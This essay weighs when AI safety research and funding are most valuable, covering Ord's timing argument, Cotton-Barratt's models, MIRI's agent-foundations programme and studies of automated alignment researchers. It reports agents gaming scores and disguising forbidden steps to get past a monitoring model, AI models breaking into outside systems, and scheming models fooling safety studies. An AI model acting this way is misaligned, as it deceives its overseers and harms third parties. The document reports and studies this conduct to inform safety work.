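In a 2014 essay, Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risk are worth more when done early. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was larger, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

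Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a movement's course helps more the sooner it happens. Training, or anything else that permanently improves a person's or an organisation's abilities, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growth can also compound. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

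Some research also has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done in 2014 rather than later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, which left time for both. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more specific research. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real, attract academics or help with fundraising.

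That decade has passed, so the same reasoning now supports more specific research than it did when he wrote. The reasoning also depends on AI being the next great upheaval. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020) gives an extreme example: if AI were 500 years away and people could run scanned human brains on computers within 20 years, nobody should work on AI safety yet.

### Why early scenarios deserve extra weight

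Ord later added a note about a consideration he had missed, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's contribution matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). In his first model, the value of a little extra work on either scenario is

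chance of the scenario × usefulness of present work / total work done in time.

Dividing by total work follows from the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute:

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon / chance of AI later | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
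| Usefulness of present work if soon / if later | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work done in time if later / if soon | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Past work aimed at later / aimed at soon | 1–10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though the paper rates early AI as much less likely. In a second model, work attracts more work, and a 1% increase in the work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. Only the first and last rows matter in this model, and their product is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

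Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early scenarios. The estimates vary too widely to justify a much stronger conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He also suspected that people avoid working on early scenarios because the work will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

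His "soon" period runs to 2035, and AI has progressed quickly since he wrote, which raises the first ratio. But the field has grown, so more work will be done even if AI comes soon, and each new researcher's share is smaller than in 2015.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that people should consider how good the future would be if they prevented a takeover. If AI takes longer to arrive, society has more time to prepare for the other problems it brings, but authoritarian countries may control more of the future. Forethought thinks efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away, and that direct work is best suited to the shorter end of that range.

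### MIRI's bet on agent design

Long-range technical work is a gamble because it is hard to foresee what advanced AI will look like. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, based on an interview with Cotton-Barratt, warned that researchers might spend years making neural networks safe only for advanced AI to use a different design. So far the leading systems are still neural networks, and the research that has struggled to find a use was based on the assumption that advanced AI would not be.

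In 2013 MIRI began to concentrate on agent foundations, also known as highly reliable agent designs. In standard mathematical models, an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and affects the world only through fixed channels. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about and also has to reason about itself. MIRI hoped to build a theory that covered this case. Its results include logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

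People disagreed about how such a theory would make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments:

- Incidental utility: the research helps with some safety problems, such as failures caused by a flawed decision procedure. This doesn't imply that it is the best research to do.
- Deconfusion: people don't yet understand concepts such as agency well enough to align advanced AI. MIRI's researchers compared this to trying to reach the Moon without calculus.
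- Precise specification: a good enough theory would let people build at least one advanced system from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
- Prediction: a theory could be so precise that people could use it to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose internal workings nobody understands.

Every argument except incidental utility includes the claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research. The rise of neural networks affects these arguments differently. Precise specification requires a developer willing to build AI from the theory, but today's leading companies train enormous networks instead. Prediction would apply to those networks, but it requires a theory of every possible agent, not just one. Deconfusion could help even without producing an exact theory, which makes it the hardest of these arguments to test.

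In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, the second programme, which Soares later judged largely a failure. It continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale. After turning to policy, it parted with the agent foundations team, as *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* announced. A staff member explained in the discussion that the leadership didn't have enough hope in the research to keep funding it, though the staff member was still glad it existed. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month.

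In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion still calls the programme "a slam dunk at the time" and says many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency. This is some evidence that the programme had incidental utility and helped with deconfusion. No leading developer is known to have built a system from the theory, so the more ambitious hopes remain unfulfilled after more than a decade.

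The history fits Ord's warning fairly well, since MIRI chose its problems before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like. But this is only one case, and early research on human feedback was used in products within five years. Defenders can also argue that deep theory takes decades and that MIRI stopped too soon. One commenter on the newsletter wanted the theory ready for when AI systems could help develop it, and AI systems have since begun to do some kinds of alignment research.

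### What automated researchers can do

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, AI agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers. A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models:

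- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in data;
- power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success);
- social bias and violations of privacy.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor, and received a score. They could see and build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitoring model checked their code before each run.

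The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed, across three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

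The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always helped in longer automated audits.

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average human idea closed 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

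Chen and colleagues reject a direct comparison between the people and the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas. For three of the seven faults, every human idea either failed to score above zero or failed the capability checks, and a second attempt might have fixed these problems. The agents had about 150 scored attempts at each fault, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues instead see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

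The agents still relied on earlier human research. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% used one published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference, but the agents that started without one had read the same literature.

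In a further experiment that was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

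### Will automation swamp human work?

An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. If agents can soon do most alignment research, they may do far more of it than people ever have. Suppose people complete 10,000 years of research before that point and agents then add the equivalent of 990,000. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, one more year of human research would be worth a hundredth of what it would be worth without the agents. Such agents would be very good tools, and Ord listed better tools as one reason to wait.

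The opposing argument is that people first have to know whether they can trust the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Tests of sycophancy have clear scores, but deciding what those scores imply about a much more capable system requires judgement, and human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

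Combining evidence is also a problem, because studies may share a false assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies each find nothing wrong. Each study would always clear an honest model, but would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them clear any model. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though every study reported its results correctly. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

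In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error about the safety of a superintelligence might show up only after someone had deployed it. Each generation of agents would also help to judge the next, so an early mistake could persist in later generations. On this view, human work on checking automated research resembles Ord's course setting and has to come before people hand the research over to the agents.

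Chen and colleagues have already found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored (2.4%). Mostly the agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the detected cheating attempts became a reported method, although the monitoring may have missed others. High scores can mislead even without cheating. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

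Both arguments can be right about different work. Someone who spends next year trying to improve a model's score on a standard sycophancy test is competing with AI agents that are cheap to run and already good at it. Finding out when such scores stop predicting behaviour is different, because the agents cannot yet check that work for themselves. However, Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on supervising tasks of this kind, so the work could be important and still yield little per researcher.

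In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating it safely but could fail in many ways. A commenter on the essay worried that capabilities research will always be easier to automate, because developers can measure its success by revenue, while alignment depends on fallible judgement. If so, capabilities could advance faster than alignment just as human checking became the bottleneck.

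### Evidence that could settle it

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several useful experiments. Researchers could give agents and people the notes and code from finished projects that the agents have not seen, and compare how well each group continues them. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI assistance. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can mark, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves.

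If assisted reviewers caught nearly all the errors, including ones that agents made by accident, it would be safer to leave research to the agents, and human work now would probably be less valuable. If convincing errors kept getting through, work on checking the agents' research would be more valuable. The best test would use faults that had no benchmark when the agents did their research, because advanced AI may fail in ways people have not anticipated.

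The value of present human research is easier to measure. Someone could repeat the August study with literature surveys that stop in different years. If agents do just as well without the latest papers, those papers contributed little to this kind of work.

### Spending now or saving

Donors can also invest their money and pay for research later. Ord noted that money earning a few percent a year would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Later donors should also know more, which is part of MacAskill's case against treating the present as the hinge of history. Automation is another reason to save, since a dollar may buy many more hours of research once AI agents are trustworthy. But money still unspent when the decisive period arrives may be useless.

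Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2032, nine years away, while one person expected it to take 52 years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments delay it.

A donor can spend $1 million on alignment research now, or invest it at 5% a year and spend about $2.08 million in 15 years. If the decisive period comes before then, the savings achieve nothing. If it comes later, people will have done four times as much research by the time it arrives, so extra work from either date counts for a quarter as much. The last column shows how much more each dollar spent later would have to achieve, through better knowledge or tools, for saving to match spending now.

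| Chance that the decisive period comes within 15 years | Improvement needed per dollar |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8.2 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 0.7 times |

Someone who expects AI late should save even if a later dollar achieves somewhat less, but someone who expects it soon should save only if later research will be about eight times as effective as research now. Ord guessed that it would be more than ten times as effective, which would justify saving, but he made that guess when the danger seemed 25 to 35 years away. Researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones they worry about, so waiting probably does less to improve their aim. Gan's finding that safety research should receive more computing power early also favours spending now.

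A donor who gives equal weight to the 80% and 10% forecasts needs about a 2.1-fold improvement, which better tools alone might provide. The donor could also hold back part of the money and release it when agents pass the tests that Bowkis and colleagues propose, or when AI progresses faster than expected. Researchers have less flexibility because they can save a year of work for later only by using it to learn or to train other people.
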